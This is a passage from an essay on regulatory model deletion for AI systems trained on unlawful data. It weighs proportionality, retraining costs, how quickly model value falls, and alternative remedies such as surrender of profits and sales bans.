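Wilf-Townsend gives an extreme example. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, and GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so they made up about 0.000009% of the training data. If using them had been unlawful, and if every token contributed equally to the model's value, deleting GPT-4 would take from OpenAI about 11 million times what it gained from using them.

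The table applies the same sum to other cases. The 1% shares are assumptions for illustration.

| Product | Data treated as unlawful | Share of the value | Deletion takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search database | Every scraped photograph | Nearly all | About the gain |
| Face search database | Photographs of one country's residents | 1% | 100 times the gain |
| Foundation model | One author's works, as long as Shakespeare's | 0.000009% | 11 million times the gain |
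| Foundation model | One country's personal data | 1% | 100 times the gain |
| Foundation model | All text scraped without consent | Nearly all | About the gain |

Whether deleting a whole model is proportionate depends less on the type of product than on how much of its data a court treats as unlawful. If British Columbia and Alberta are right that no scraper can get the consent their laws require, almost all the training data of a model like GPT-4 could be unlawful, although each province's law protects only some of the people in that data. A French order covering French residents would concern a small share of either Clearview's database or a chatbot's training data.

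Removing that share affects a face search engine more than a chatbot. The search engine cannot find a person whose photographs it doesn't have, and photographs of other people can't replace them. A chatbot trained without the running club's race report would work just as well.

The value that data adds to a model does not simply depend on its volume, either. Lee's example is CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters built on GPT-4 and tuned with more than 30,000 legal questions. The questions are a tiny part of the total training data, but they may account for much of the product's value because customers pay for legal work. Nobody has suggested that the questions were unlawful, but if they had been, deleting the tuned version and keeping GPT-4 would be roughly proportionate.

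Web text has the opposite problem. Many pages repeat the same facts, so removing any one newspaper from the training data might barely affect the model, while removing all of them could damage it badly. If a court values each claimant's data separately, every share looks close to zero and the developer keeps everything. Wilf-Townsend therefore suggests handling small claims together in class actions. In *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an earlier version of his argument, he named the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate. He is more cautious in the 2025 article, where he accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data.

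It is less clear whether deletion is proportionate for Clearview's recognition network than for its photographs. The company trained the network on scraped pictures, so the unlawful share of the data may be very large. But other companies could train a similar network on the faces of people who agreed, as Everalbum's order allowed. Scraping therefore saved Clearview some time and money on the network, but the company would have no search database without scraping.

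### What would a replacement cost?

*V* is higher than the company's actual loss if the company can train a lawful replacement. Its loss is then the cost of retraining plus whatever it gives up while it waits for the replacement. Wilf-Townsend puts the cost of training the most advanced language models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A simple sum shows where such figures come from. Assume that a large model needs 30 million hours of work by AI chips, and that a chip rents for $3 an hour:

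30 million × $3 = $90 million

With 16,000 chips, the run would take about 78 days. The number of hours and the price are both assumptions, and doubling either one doubles the bill. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, staff, safety testing, the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, lost sales, and the work customers would have to do to adapt their products. But developers regularly train new models anyway, so a company that left the unlawful data out of its next planned model would pay much less.

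The maximum GDPR fine exceeds $90 million for any company with a worldwide turnover above $2.25 billion. An order to retrain might therefore cost a large developer no more than a fine that European law already allows.

Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a cheaper method that, like SISA's slices, relies on copies of the weights saved during training. The developer would return to the last copy saved before the unlawful data came in and resume training from there with clean data. This would work well for a dataset added late, such as CoCounsel's legal questions, but it would help little with scraped personal data. Developers mix that data throughout the web text, so the last clean copy might be from the first minutes of training.

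Wilf-Townsend's test would allow deletion where it does the most damage to the company and its customers. When only a small share of the training data is unlawful, deletion looks disproportionate because it takes far more than the company gained, yet the company can train a similar model on the remaining data and survive. When nearly all the data are unlawful, deletion looks proportionate, but the company may have nothing left to train a replacement on. Wilf-Townsend does advise public regulators to take extra care, because a private claimant can accept payment instead of deletion, while a regulator can hardly sell permission to keep breaking the law.

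### What does late deletion still achieve?

Clarifai deleted its models more than eleven years after it received OkCupid's photos, and the FTC began investigating only in 2019, as The Next Web reported. The FTC issued its Cambridge Analytica order five years after the Facebook data was collected. Canada's regulators published their findings on GPT-4 three years after its release, by which time OpenAI had retired it.

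AI models lose value quickly over such periods. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

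Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more text to work through a problem. The table shows how much work that initially cost $1 million would cost later if each rate held.

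| Time since the start | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold a year | Falling by about half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $77,000 | $200,000 | $480,000 |
| Two years | $5,900 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Three years | $460 | $8,000 | $110,000 |

These figures are all for running models, not training them, and they don't cover face recognition in 2014. But they suggest that by the end of a three-year case, the model a regulator wants to delete may have lost between about 90% and almost all of its commercial value. Even at the lowest estimate, late deletion is a weak penalty, and the company keeps what it earned in the meantime.

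Late deletion can still protect people. An outdated model that has memorised someone's home address can reveal the address for as long as anyone runs the model. Deletion also stops the company from using the old model to help train new ones, if it has not already done so.

Deleting a model after its retirement does less damage than deleting it earlier, because customers have usually moved on, and this should make an order easier to justify. For instance, destroying the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after OpenAI had retired them would have harmed few users and prevented any later leak or reuse.

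Photographs keep their value much longer than models. A picture from 2014 can still identify the person in it, and an engineer can use it to train the latest recognition network. Deleting Clearview's database late therefore achieves much more than deleting an old chatbot. A regulator has to act early against a model, as Ireland's regulator did when it went to court over X's use of posts.

### Comparing the alternatives

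The FTC has sometimes chosen a milder remedy than deletion. Its 2023 order over Alexa let Amazon keep the models already trained on children's recordings. Wilf-Townsend explains that the order barred Amazon from using recordings to create or improve any model after deleting them as the law required. The FTC's order against Ring the same year required deletion except where this was "technically infeasible".

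The table rates the main options for a developer within the regulator's reach.

| Remedy | Deterrence | Harm to users | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the dataset | Weak, because the company keeps the model | Almost none | Fair; a regulator needs an audit to rule out hidden copies |
| Leaving the data out of the next version | Moderate, if the order sets a deadline for retiring the old model | Low | Fair with good training records, poor without them |
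| Output suppression | Very weak | Low | Good for checking outputs, though filters miss some cases |
| Surrender of profits | Strong if the sum includes avoided costs | None directly | Good where the company has assets, but hard to calculate |
| Sales ban | Strong in a large market | High while it lasts | Good, because customers and app stores are local |
| Deleting the model | Strong early, weak after several years | High for a foundation model | Poor, because a copy is easy to hide |

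When only a small share of a foundation model's training data is unlawful, the best of these is to make the company leave that data out of the next version by a fixed date, delete the dataset and pay over what it gained. Without the payment, the company would keep the benefit of its head start. The payment should be based on avoided costs, such as a reasonable licence fee, since a developer that spends heavily may have no net profit to surrender. For copyright cases, Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time the model produces something too close to a protected work. That suits songs and novels better than home addresses, because nobody should be able to buy the right to reveal someone's address.

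Output suppression is the weakest penalty, but it takes effect fastest. It can protect someone whose illness a chatbot is revealing while the developer trains a clean model, as long as the regulator treats it as temporary.

A sales ban is better suited to a harmful use, such as Rite Aid's, or to a company that ignores other orders. In Europe, a ban or an order to surrender profits would probably achieve no more against Clearview than the unpaid fines have.

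Whole-model deletion makes most sense for a specialised model that owes most of its value to unlawful data, especially if the company knew it was breaking the law. It is also justified for any model that keeps exposing people's private information after the developer has tried to stop it. For other foundation models, a regulator could order deletion but postpone it until a clean replacement is ready, with a deadline that the developer cannot extend by itself. Customers would keep their service, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish on time.
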